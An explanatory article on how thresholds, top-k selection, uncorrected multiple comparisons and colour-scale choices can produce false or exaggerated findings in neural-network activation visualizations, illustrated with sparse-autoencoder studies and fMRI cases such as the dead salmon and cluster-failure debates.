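# How thresholds, selection and display choices create false findings in activation visualizations

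## How an activation visualization is made

An activation visualization is a picture of the activations inside a neural network. An activation is the number that one unit in the network outputs for one input. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, draw activations as heatmaps, lists of the texts that activate a unit most, curves running from the first layer to the last, graphs of connected parts, and scatter plots. Even a small language model produces trillions of activations over an ordinary collection of text, but a figure has room for a few thousand marks at best, so somebody has to choose which activations to show. Those choices can create a pattern in the figure that the network does not have, or make a real pattern look stronger or tidier than it is.

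### The parts of the network

Most activation visualizations come from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a shared channel, with each layer reading the list, computing something from it and adding the result back. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting values plus everything earlier layers have added. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and a stream of 2,304 numbers per token (Gemma Team, *Gemma 2*, 2024).

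Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head assigns a weight to every position it can access, then copies in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. Gemma-2-2B has eight heads per layer, 208 in all. The MLP works on one token at a time and passes the stream through a wide row of simple nonlinear units. In interpretability papers, "neurons" usually means these units, but *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that the word can refer to a single dimension of any activation.

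A single neuron often responds strongly to several things that have nothing to do with each other, which makes a picture of one neuron hard to read. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get round this. It is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here the d's are the directions, and nearly all of the z's are zero for any one token. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and its z is its activation. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "latent" to distinguish the learned directions from "features", the concepts that the model supposedly represents. A claim that a given latent matches such a concept needs evidence.

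A probe is a simpler tool. Researchers train a classifier or regression to predict some property of the text, such as its sentiment, from the activations at one point in the network. High accuracy means the property can be decoded from those activations, but Barez and colleagues stress that this doesn't show the network uses it.

### From recording to label

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of a realistic size on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, 32 times the width of the stream. They trained on 500 million tokens of text, in sequences of 512 tokens.

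The first step is to record the activations. A complete record is a table with four dimensions: examples, tokens, layers and units. Such tables grow quickly, and Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (over 22,000 terabytes) to train their public collection of SAEs. Working at only one of 26 layers leaves out 96% of the residual stream. At that layer, 500 million tokens and 73,728 latents still give about 37 trillion values. SAEs are designed to make nearly all of these values zero. At the sparsity that Korznikov and colleagues used for labelling, an average of 160 latents are active on each token, so 99.8% of the values are zero. SAEs therefore apply a threshold before the visualization begins. Some keep only a fixed number of the largest values, while those of Lieberum and colleagues learn a separate cut-off for each latent and set any value below it to zero.

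Scoring reduces a latent's values along a text to one number. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) scores each latent in two ways, by its highest activation anywhere in the text and by the share of tokens on which it is above zero. On a 512-token sequence, either score replaces 512 values with one, which reduces the 37 trillion values to 72 billion. The choice of score can change which text ranks first. If a latent activates at 20 on a single token of one text and at 1 on three hundred tokens of another, the first text ranks higher by maximum activation but lower by frequency.

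Filtering removes latents that look useless. Korznikov and colleagues dropped "dead" latents, those with an activation frequency below one in a million, which removed about 0.1% of a fully trained dictionary, or about 74 latents. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that rewrite text to activate a chosen latent, set the floor at one in 100,000. It also discarded latents active more than 2% of the time, because results for always-on units are hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues mention one in 10,000 as a possible cut-off and advise adapting it to the case. A latent that fires on one token in 50,000 passes the first two filters and fails the last, although it would fire ten thousand times over 500 million tokens.

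Selection discards far more data. Korznikov and colleagues drew 200 latents at random, 0.3% of the dictionary, and for each one took up to 15 of the sequences that activated it most. With a corpus the size of the training text, that would keep at most 3,000 of 72 billion pairs of latent and sequence, or one in 24 million. Drawing latents at random shrinks the data without favouring any outcome. But top-k selection (keeping only the k highest scores) favours extremes by construction, so the sequences kept for each latent are a poor guide to the rest. MaxAct*, a labelling method that *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses for comparison, selects less narrowly by storing a latent's 1,000 strongest activations and sampling 15 of them uniformly. The printed figure may show fewer examples still. The dashboards in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) show 4 of 15 activating texts.

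Researchers also apply top-k selection to the units. To find a latent for a concept such as sentiment, Korznikov and colleagues compared each latent's mean activation on positive and negative examples. In the strictest version of the test, they kept only the best latent in the dictionary.

Next, a threshold determines which tokens are marked as active. A display might show each example's strongest token with 18 tokens of context on either side, and mark every token whose activation is at least 60% of that example's maximum. For a 512-token sequence, that window shows about 37 tokens, or 7%. Because the threshold depends on each example's maximum, the display can treat equal activations differently. It would mark an activation of 4 in an example that peaks at 5, but not in one that peaks at 50.

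Scaling fits the surviving values to a fixed range of numbers or colours. *Circuit Insights* describes a recipe that lists each token beside its activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. This step removes no tokens, but it hides the original magnitudes. If each latent is scaled separately, one that peaks at 3 and one that peaks at 300 can produce identical columns of numbers.

The last step is to label the latent. Korznikov and colleagues gave the top sequences to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, and asked for a short description such as "sentiment terms". This description then stands in for everything the latent did across the corpus. To grade it, they built a test set of 100 sequences per latent, 50 that activate it at varying strengths and 50 random ones that do not, and had a separate GPT-4o-mini use the description to predict which sequences activate the latent. The share of correct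 predictions is the auto-interpretability score, and one type of fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Outsiders cannot always trace how a label was made. Many researchers take their labels from Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, and *Circuit Insights* reports finding no detailed documentation of how the site's descriptions were produced.

Other visualizations apply these steps differently. A layer curve often uses a probe's accuracy as its score and plots one point per layer. A heatmap of attention heads reduces each head to one coloured cell, and a pruned graph applies its threshold to the connections between units.

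### Four terms from statistics

A null hypothesis is the assumption that the claimed effect is absent. In the guessing test, it is that the description has no bearing on when the latent fires, so the guesser might as well toss a coin. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the actual one if the null hypothesis is true. Tossing a coin would get 60 or more of 100 guesses right about 2.8% of the time, so 60 correct guesses have a p-value of 0.028. This does not mean there is a 2.8% chance that the description is wrong.

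Effect size is how large the difference is, here ten percentage points above chance. A smaller effect can produce the same p-value when there is more data. With 10,000 sequences instead of 100, a guesser who is right 51% of the time also reaches a p-value of about 0.02, even though the description is nearly worthless. A small p-value is therefore weak evidence that an effect deserves a figure.

Held-out data are examples not used to choose the unit, set the threshold or write the label. They are needed because the top 15 sequences were selected for their extreme activations. Measuring the unit on those same sequences, a mistake known as circular analysis, means the result includes any chance effects that helped put them at the top.

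### The comparison with brain scans

Functional brain imaging ran into these problems first. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures a signal related to blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain, called voxels, while a person performs a task. The dominant classical analysis, described in *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health* (2026), fits a linear model to each voxel separately. The model is Y = Xβ + ε, where Y is the voxel's signal over time, X is the signal that the task should produce, β is the strength of the response and ε is the noise. The analysis then tests whether β differs between conditions. A typical experiment involves more than 100,000 such tests, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. The results form a map of z-values, which measure how far each estimate lies from zero relative to its uncertainty.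 The procedure in *An Antidote to the Imager's Fallacy* applies a threshold such as 2.3 to this map, then calculates how likely the remaining clusters of voxels would be under the null hypothesis. *Seeing more than the Tip of the Iceberg* reports that published figures commonly show the clusters that pass, in a few example images. The coloured patches in these figures therefore show which tests passed, while the grey areas include everything from no response to a response just below the threshold. An analysis that did not correct for the number of tests once produced such patches in a dead salmon.

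The SAE figure is built in much the same way, with 73,728 latents in place of the scan's voxels, but researchers can measure and manipulate a network more directly than a brain. A scanner takes a noisy, indirect reading of a brain that will not be in the same state again. Researchers can rerun a network on the same text and get the same activations, apart from rounding, so the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from which texts and which trained copy of the network they chose. They can also delete a head or overwrite an activation and watch the output change. If they randomize the weights and repeat the whole analysis, they get a null baseline, which shows what the same procedure produces on a system that lacks the claimed structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) counts this freedom as an advantage over other sciences and points out that several such baselines take no more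 compute than a single pass through the model. Researchers can therefore often measure what chance alone would produce in a network, whereas brain imagers had to argue about what it would put on their maps.

Cluster tests, however, do not carry over to the latents of an ordinary SAE. These tests rely on neighbouring voxels, which tend to behave alike, whereas the order of SAE latents is arbitrary. Latent 4,001 has no special relation to latent 4,002, and renumbering the whole dictionary would not change what it computes.

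### Three kinds of error

The most obvious failure is a visualization that shows structure the network does not have. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example using BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Across 300 film-review sentences, some combinations of layer and direction correlated with the sentiment of the review at p < 0.05, and a heatmap marked them in colour. The network had learned nothing, so the coloured cells could not be evidence that it had learned to represent sentiment.

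Selection can also make a real effect look larger than it is. Suppose a latent separates positive from negative reviews with 60% accuracy on new text. On the reviews used to pick it out of 73,728 candidates, its accuracy might well be 75%. In a well-known case from brain imaging, analyses that used the same data for selection and measurement reported inflated correlations between brain activity and behaviour. Showing that an effect is above zero doesn't reveal this exaggeration, because the effect is real, but measuring it on held-out data does.

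Finally, a picture can make an effect look more localized or more specific than it is. Transformers may hold the same information in many components, and Barez and colleagues warn that a single component can strongly affect the output and still account for little of how the network produces it. A heatmap can show one bright head only because a dozen others fell just below the threshold. Similarly, a latent whose top 15 texts are all legal contracts may also fire, more weakly, on all kinds of formal prose. Finding these errors requires measuring the heads and texts that the picture left out, because measuring the bright head again on new data or reading 15 more contracts will not reveal them.

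## Thresholds applied to thousands of tests at once

Researchers who mark "significant" units in a figure usually apply the same p-value cut-off to each unit separately. The cut-off limits how often any single test comes out positive by chance, but the number of false positives in the whole figure also depends on how many tests were run. Even a strict cut-off can let through many false positives across thousands of tests. The best-known demonstration is a brain-imaging study of a dead fish.

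### The dead salmon

*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* describes an ordinary fMRI experiment on a dead salmon. Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to identify each person's emotion, a task they later gave to human volunteers. Ten-second blocks of photographs alternated with twelve-second rests. Standard software then tested each voxel for a difference in signal between photographs and rest.

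To count as active, a voxel had to reach t(131) > 3.15. The t-value is the estimated difference divided by its standard error, and 131 is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent measurements left after fitting the model. A voxel that doesn't respond to the photographs has about a 0.001 probability of passing. Active voxels also had to form a cluster of at least three. A cluster of 81 mm³ in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column met both criteria.

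Bennett and colleagues' conference poster on the same scan reports 16 significant voxels out of 8,064. Chance alone would produce about eight on average, but 16 is not very surprising because the software had blurred neighbouring voxels together, and this makes false positives tend to occur in clusters.

When the researchers repeated the test with each of two corrections for the number of voxels, no active voxels remained. One correction limited the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the scan. The other limited the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the voxels declared active. The result was the same at the usual level of 0.05 and at a very lenient 0.25.

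Uncorrected analyses were common at the time. Bennett and colleagues reviewed the 2008 issues of five journals and found that, in total, 143 of 490 fMRI studies (29%) did not correct for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 presenters did not correct for them. Some researchers chose which comparisons to correct based on the results. Because all the major software packages included a correction, Bennett and colleagues suspected that people skipped it to avoid losing results.

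### How false positives accumulate

Suppose a researcher tests m units, none of which has anything to do with the property in question, and each test has probability α of a false positive. A single test avoids one with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, all m of them avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m, so the probability of at least one false positive is

FWER = 1 − (1 − α)^m

At α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate (FWER), is 64% for twenty tests and 99.4% for a hundred. Lowering α to 0.001 keeps the FWER below 5% only up to 51 tests, which is enough for a curve with one point per layer but not for a map of attention heads.

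| Units tested, none with a real effect | Expected false positives at p < 0.001 | Chance of at least one, if independent | Bonferroni cut-off for a 5% FWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B | 0.03 | 2.6% | 0.0019 |
| 208 attention heads of Gemma-2-2B | 0.2 | 19% | 0.00024 |
| 8,064 voxels of the salmon scan | 8 | over 99.9% | 0.000006 |
| 73,728 latents of one SAE | 74 | over 99.9% | 0.0000007 |

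The expected number of false positives is m × α, whether or not the tests are independent. Dependence affects how much the actual number varies from sample to sample. If many latents respond to the same words, an unlucky sample of texts can push all of them over the threshold together, while another sample produces no false positives.

The number of tests, m, includes every test that could have put a mark in the figure. If a researcher searches a dictionary of 73,728 latents for the ten most strongly associated with sentiment and reports only those ten with their p-values, m is 73,728. A reader who sees only the ten rows cannot work this out, and all ten could have p < 0.001 even if no latent in the dictionary is related to sentiment.

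### Two ways to correct

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the FWER at 5% for 73,728 latents, each latent has to reach p < 0.05/73,728, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷. This works even if the tests are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, and 73,728 probabilities of 0.05/73,728 add up to 0.05.

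Weaker effects no longer pass under the Bonferroni cut-off. With 1,000 texts, a latent's activation has to correlate with the label at about 0.10, in either direction, to reach p < 0.001, and at about 0.16 to pass the Bonferroni cut-off. The problem is worse for rare latents. Suppose half the texts in a large corpus are positive, and a latent fires on ten texts, all of them positive. This would happen by chance about one time in a thousand, so the latent narrowly reaches p < 0.001 in a one-sided test, and ten texts cannot give a lower p-value. To pass the Bonferroni cut-off for the full dictionary, a latent needs to fire on at least 21 texts, all positive. One remedy is to drop rare latents before testing, which lowers m and is legitimate as long as the filter ignores the labels.

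Bonferroni correction also loses statistical power when tests are correlated. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* calls it far too conservative for fMRI, where neighbouring voxels share much of their signal, so a scan involves fewer independent tests than voxels.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate (FDR). A researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, chooses an acceptable FDR, q, and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no greater than kq/m. The first k results count as discoveries.

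The rule compares the number of latents that fall below a cut-off with the number expected to do so by chance. With 73,728 latents and a cut-off of 0.00034, chance would produce about 25 false positives. If 500 latents fall below that cut-off, about 25 of them, or 5%, are probably false. The procedure uses the highest cut-off that keeps this estimated share at or below q. If only 30 latents had fallen below 0.00034, nearly all of them could have been due to chance, and the procedure would have needed a much stricter cut-off.

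A fixed threshold lacks this adjustment. At p < 0.001, a search of the same dictionary might return 1,000 latents for one concept and 90 for another. Roughly 7% of the first list and about 80% of the second would be false positives, but the figures showing them would have the same caption.

The choice of correction depends on the figure's purpose. If the claim is that a particular latent tracks sentiment, a single false positive would invalidate it, so limiting the FWER makes sense. If the figure lists candidates for further experiments, a few false positives do little harm, and the FDR is the more useful limit. When there are no real effects, the two rates are equal, because any discovery is false. The salmon result at 0.25 is therefore reassuring, since the procedure allowed up to a 25% chance of a false discovery and still found none. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee assumes that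 the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways, and other kinds of dependence require a modified version.

### The same error in a language model

In the heatmap of a randomly initialized BERT mentioned earlier, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats the error from the salmon study. The paper averages the activations of each of the 300 IMDb sentences over its tokens, then computes the principal components at each layer, which are the directions along which these averages vary most. Each cell stands for one layer and one component, and is coloured if the sentences' positions along that component correlate with their sentiment labels at p < 0.05, with no correction for multiple tests.

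With 300 sentences, a component can pass the p < 0.05 threshold with a correlation of about 0.11, which accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in the labels. In a grid of 12 layers by 20 components, about 12 of the 240 cells would pass by chance. A Bonferroni correction would raise the required correlation to about 0.21. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* predicts that the coloured cells, all individually weak, would not pass either a Bonferroni or a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

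The same work calls this the easy case. The coloured cells are a problem only because the researchers tested many cells and judged each as if it were the only one, so correcting for the number of tests removes them. Correction does not help when the association is real but has nothing to do with learning. An untrained network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can pick up words like "awful" and predict sentiment better than chance. More data would make that result more significant, and it would pass any correction. Researchers have to compare the trained network with a random one to see that the result has nothing to do with learning.

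### Why a stricter fixed cut-off is not enough

Many brain imagers who skipped formal correction took other precautions. According to Bennett and colleagues, they typically used a p threshold between 0.001 and 0.005 and ignored clusters smaller than a minimum set between 6 and 20 voxels. Both rules remove some false positives, but researchers applied the same values to searches of 15,000 voxels and of 45,000. At p < 0.001, the larger search produces three times as many false positives. The same rule can be too strict for one search and too loose for another, and a reader can't tell which from the figure.

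The minimum cluster size gives less protection against false findings than it appears to. Chance results would rarely land next to each other if voxels were independent, but neighbouring voxels in a real scan share noise, and smoothing makes them share more of it, so a chance peak tends to raise the voxels around it too. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which p < 0.005 with a ten-voxel minimum produced "significant" clusters from pure noise almost every time.

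Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested a stricter version on real scans. They set the threshold at p < 0.001 and required a cluster of about 80 mm³ (ten voxels of 2 × 2 × 2 mm). They ran 80,000 group comparisons with no true difference between the groups. With all but one of the software tools they tried, 50% to 90% of comparisons produced at least one false cluster.

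Researchers can make the same mistake with a layer curve by trusting an effect only if it appears at several layers in a row. The residual stream carries most of its contents from one layer to the next, so a direction that correlates with the label by chance at layer 10 will often still do so at layers 11 and 12. Significant results at three consecutive layers may therefore be closer to one piece of evidence than three.

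### When the correction is itself wrong

Most fMRI studies that corrected for multiple comparisons used a formal version of the cluster rule. The software first applies a cut-off, called the cluster-defining threshold, to each voxel. It then uses a mathematical model of noise to calculate how large a cluster must be to appear by chance in only 5% of studies, and keeps the clusters above that size. If the noise model is right, the FWER should be 5%.

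Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson checked this by running the full procedure on data that contained no real effect. They took scans of healthy people lying at rest, invented task timings, and analysed the scans as if the people had done the task. They looked either for activation in one group or for a difference between two groups of similar people split at random. They ran 1,000 random analyses for each combination of settings, and the share with a positive result was the true error rate. The preprint covered 396 people and about two million analyses in the three main software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), covered three million analyses.

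Testing voxels one by one kept error rates at or below 5%, but cluster tests did not. With a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01, their error rate reached 60% in the preprint and 70% in the published paper. A threshold of 0.001 gave much lower error rates, though they were often still above 5%. The paper attributes the problem mainly to the noise model, which assumed that the similarity between voxels falls off quickly with distance. In real scans, some similarity persists over longer distances, so noise forms larger clusters than the model allows for. This matters most with a loose threshold, which produces large clusters.

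A permutation test avoids the assumption. To compare two groups, it shuffles the group labels many times, records the largest cluster after each shuffle, and uses those sizes to set the limit. This kept the error rate close to 5% in the two-group comparisons. The test was less reliable for activation in a single group, where it flips the signs of people's results instead, which assumes the errors are symmetric.

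The paper's summary overstated its results by questioning the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, an estimate of the entire literature, and the press repeated the number. Nichols and his coauthors asked the journal to replace the sentence with one about "a number of fMRI studies" and weakly significant results. The journal at first refused because it considered the change a matter of interpretation, not fact. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols wrote that he regretted the number and worked out a better one. Of 40,000 papers, about 80% contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those used cluster inference, and 24% of those used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, which leaves about 3,500 papers. By the same calculation, some 13,000 papers had used no correction at all, which is arguably more worrying.

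Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, objected to the results themselves. They reran the simulations for *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017) and called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist". They pointed out that most error rates in the published paper were between 20% and 40% at the looser threshold and between 5% and 15% at the stricter one, and that the 70% came from the worst combination of settings. They also showed that a much-publicized 15-year-old bug in AFNI had made little difference. In their reply, printed with Brown and Behrmann's *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson agreed about the bug and conceded that leading with the highest figure had given too pessimistic a view. Even so, error rates of 20% to 40% are four to eight times the nominal 5%.

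Another objection was that people at rest are still thinking, so their scans are not a true null. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson replied in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (2017) that they had also found the same error rates after splitting people doing a real task into two random groups. In *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston accepted the failure at loose thresholds but regarded it as well known and limited to those thresholds. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) later tested more realistic task timings, including ones that differed from person to person, and found essentially the same inflation. It estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies used the worst setting. The replies therefore greatly reduced the number of doubtful studies but did not overturn the central result.

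The closer an affected study's result was to the significance cutoff, the more doubtful it is. In the same exchange of letters, Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada reanalysed real task data with a permutation-based limit on the FDR. Nearly all clusters found with the 0.001 threshold survived, but among those found with the 0.01 threshold, only clusters with a corrected p-value below 0.00001 survived reliably.

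The warnings only partly changed practice. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* covered 388 papers and found far fewer uncorrected results than older surveys. But of the 270 papers that used cluster inference, 142 either used a threshold looser than 0.001 or did not report one. Most FSL users kept the software's default of 0.01.

Researchers can also get more results by choosing a more lenient correction. Stanford's *Big problems for common fMRI thresholding methods* (2015) describes a growing number of papers that did nearly all their analysis in FSL or SPM and then switched to AFNI, which had more lenient cluster limits, for the correction. The words "corrected for multiple comparisons" in a caption therefore mean little unless the correction suits the data. Interpretability researchers can check their correction by shuffling the labels on their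 texts, rerunning the whole search and counting how many units still pass the threshold.

### What recent SAE papers do

Researchers who test many latents do not yet share a standard for handling multiple comparisons. Enkhbayar (2025) complains in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* that interpretability papers often report correlations without accounting for the number of comparisons. Some work from 2025 and 2026 does account for it, in different ways.

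*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a fixed threshold to decide whether each of 141 latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, has a recognizable meaning. A judge sees four stretches of sequence that activate the latent and one that does not, and tries to pick out the one that does not. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The software marks a latent as interpretable if the judge beats chance at p < 0.05. Of the 61 latents that pass, about seven could have done so by chance if most of the 141 were meaningless. For the reported results, the researchers instead required 50% accuracy, which corresponds to p ≤ 0.001 even for the latents with the fewest trials. This threshold is strict enough for 141 tests, where it would admit at most 0.14 false positives on average, but the same p-value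 applied to 73,728 latents would admit about 74.

The Boltz-1 researchers also disclose that the group of latents they studied was not their first choice. An earlier comparison found no difference, and a broader sample showed a correlation that they attributed partly to how they had defined their measures. Attempts like these can also produce a result by chance, but correcting across 141 latents does not account for them.

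Enkhbayar limits the FDR with a method called knockoffs. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences and an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and built a synthetic copy of each one. The copies correlate with one another as the real latents do, but the procedure that generates them never sees the sentiment labels. A regression then predicts sentiment from all 1,024 columns at once, and each latent's score is the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its copy's:

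W = |β| − |β̃|

A useless latent should score below its copy as often as above it. The number of latents that score below their copies by a wide margin therefore estimates how many useless ones score above theirs by the same margin. At a target FDR of 0.1, the method set the margin at 0.158 and selected 129 latents. This selection meets the target only if at most 11 latents scored below their copies by at least that margin.

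Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the examined latents carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise. The first claim is reasonable, with around 13 of the 129 selected latents expected to be false positives. The second does not follow, because a latent can fail the test for lack of data, or because another latent carries the same information and takes its place in the regression. The guarantee on false positives also depends on how closely the copies resemble the real latents, and Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a rough fit for activations that are mostly zero. The filter left 98% of the dictionary untested.

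*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to latents from three families of language models. It selects latents using 7,063 prompts and measures their effects using 1,755 others. It applies the correction separately within each of eleven tasks, which limits the false discovery rate for each task but not across all eleven. If the rate were set at 0.05 and no latent had a real effect, the chance of at least one false discovery across eleven independent tasks could be as high as 43%.

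Their main result is that latents that pass the threshold can have little effect on the output, or the opposite effect from the one their statistical association with it predicts. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The procedure selected 39 latents for this task. Switching off the top-ranked one barely changes the probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, but the broader pattern agrees with it. The statistical association correctly predicted whether switching a latent off would raise or lower the answer's probability in only 17% to 35% of cases where there was any effect. Predictions from the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in an activation, were right in 91% to 97%.

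## Cut-offs, colour scales and clipping in heatmaps

A heatmap turns an array of numbers into colours, and the same array can produce very different pictures. Correcting for multiple tests makes a coloured cell less likely to be a false positive, but researchers must still choose how to show the cells that fail, whether to give negative values their own colour, and what number the brightest colour represents. In both brain imaging and machine learning, these choices have changed what readers conclude from the same data.

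### One array, several pictures

Suppose a heatmap shows how much each of six neighbouring pixels in an image affects a network's output. The table gives the original values and the results of five common treatments.

| Treatment | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5.2 | 4.8 | −9 | 1 | 0 |
| Hide values below 5 | 10 | 5.2 | blank | blank | blank | blank |
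| Take absolute values | 10 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Clip to the range −5 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average with neighbours | 7.6 | 6.7 | 0.3 | −1.1 | −2.7 | 0.5 |
| Multiply by image brightness (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hiding values below 5 makes pixel 2 look active and pixel 3 inactive, although they differ by only 0.4. It also hides pixel 4, which has the second-largest effect, because that effect is negative. Taking absolute values brings pixel 4 back, but in almost the same colour as pixel 1, so a reader can't tell that one raises the output and the other lowers it.

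Clipping sets every value beyond a limit to the limit itself. This keeps an outlier from taking up most of the colour scale. If one pixel has a value of 100 and the rest lie between 0 and 5, an unclipped linear scale leaves a twentieth of its range for the rest. But clipping also makes two pixels beyond the limit look identical, even if one value is nearly twice the other. The limit may also be a percentile of each image's own values. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, clipping at the 99th percentile gives about 500 pixels the brightest colour, whether their values are large or tiny.

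Smoothing makes a noisy map easier to read, but here it nearly erases pixel 3 and shrinks the effect at pixel 4 from −9 to −1.1, because positive and negative neighbours cancel. It can also turn a single spike into a patch, as when the row 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 becomes 0, 3, 3, 3, 0.

The last treatment multiplies the map by the image, counting black as 0 and white as 1. The largest value becomes 0 because pixel 1 is black. With a photograph of a pale bird on a black background, even a map of random numbers would take the bird's shape. Laying a half-transparent map over the photograph causes a milder form of this problem, since viewers see the bird's outline whether or not the map contains it.

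### A near-zero map at full contrast

Rescaling each image separately can make an almost empty map look as strong as a real one. A common formula turns the lowest value into black (0) and the highest into white (255):

brightness = 255 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

| | Values | Brightness, each map scaled separately | Brightness, both maps on a scale from 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0, 2, 5, 8 | 0, 64, 159, 255 | 0, 64, 159, 255 |
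| Map B | 0.003, 0, 0.008, 0.001 | 96, 0, 255, 32 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The largest value in Map B is a thousandth of the largest in Map A, but with separate scales both maps run from black to white. On a shared scale, Map B is completely black.

The formula also changes the brightness assigned to zero. Zero gets a brightness of 64 in a map that runs from −1 to 3, and 191 in one that runs from −3 to 1. The same grey can therefore stand for a positive effect in one panel and a negative effect in another.

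A shared scale with a numbered colour bar avoids both problems, although it may hide a weak but real pattern. Separate scales are reasonable for comparing the shapes of two maps if the figure shows each scale's range.

### Seventy teams and one set of scans

Brain imaging provides the best evidence that cut-offs can create disagreement. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 research teams the same fMRI scans of 108 people making decisions under risk. Each team used its usual methods to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way.

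The teams often reached different conclusions. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result, compared with about 6% for each of three others and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five. On average across the nine hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority; an even split would have been 50%.

The teams also submitted thresholded and unthresholded maps of the whole brain. Among voxels that any team marked as active, the median overlap between thresholded maps was between 0.00 and 0.06, depending on the hypothesis. The unthresholded maps were more alike. Their average correlation was between 0.18 and 0.52, and between 0.44 and 0.85 within the largest group of similar maps.

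Two maps can be highly correlated but overlap little after thresholding. Suppose one team's map has z-values of 3.6, 3.3, 3.2 and 1.0 in four voxels, and another team's values are all 20% lower. The maps correlate perfectly, but with a threshold of 3, the first has three active voxels and the second has none, so the overlap is zero. *Isolating the sources of pipeline-variability in group-level task-fMRI results* compared analysis software and also found that pairs of maps that correlated highly often had much less overlap after thresholding.

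When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold and one definition of each region to every map, the results varied about as much as before, so the teams' different choices of threshold were not the main cause. This fits the example, in which both maps have the same threshold and differ only in strength. Some of the disagreement was unrelated to thresholds. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to the majority's, and four of those teams had used a statistical model that did not separate the response to gains from the response to the task in general.

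Taylor, Reynolds and colleagues (2023) used the same maps to argue that the teams differed mainly in the strength of their results. They urged researchers to highlight significant results and show as much as possible of the rest. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, attributed the apparent variability primarily to thresholding the maps before comparing them. This overstates the effect of thresholding, because average correlations of 0.18 to 0.52 leave plenty of disagreement that thresholding did not create. At many voxels, the maps also varied several times more than Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues would have expected even across different data sets. Because the teams analysed the same scans, including their noise, similar maps don't guarantee that the pattern would reappear in other people.

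### How a cut-off makes an effect look local

A threshold can also make a widespread effect look confined to one place. Taylor and colleagues give an example from an attention experiment in which both sides of a brain slice respond similarly, but the response on the left is weaker and falls below the threshold. The thresholded map shows a single significant patch on the right, so a reader could conclude that only the right side responds. They also show three other possible maps that would look the same after thresholding. In one, the left side responds in the opposite direction. In another, it barely responds, and the third is probably noise or an artefact.

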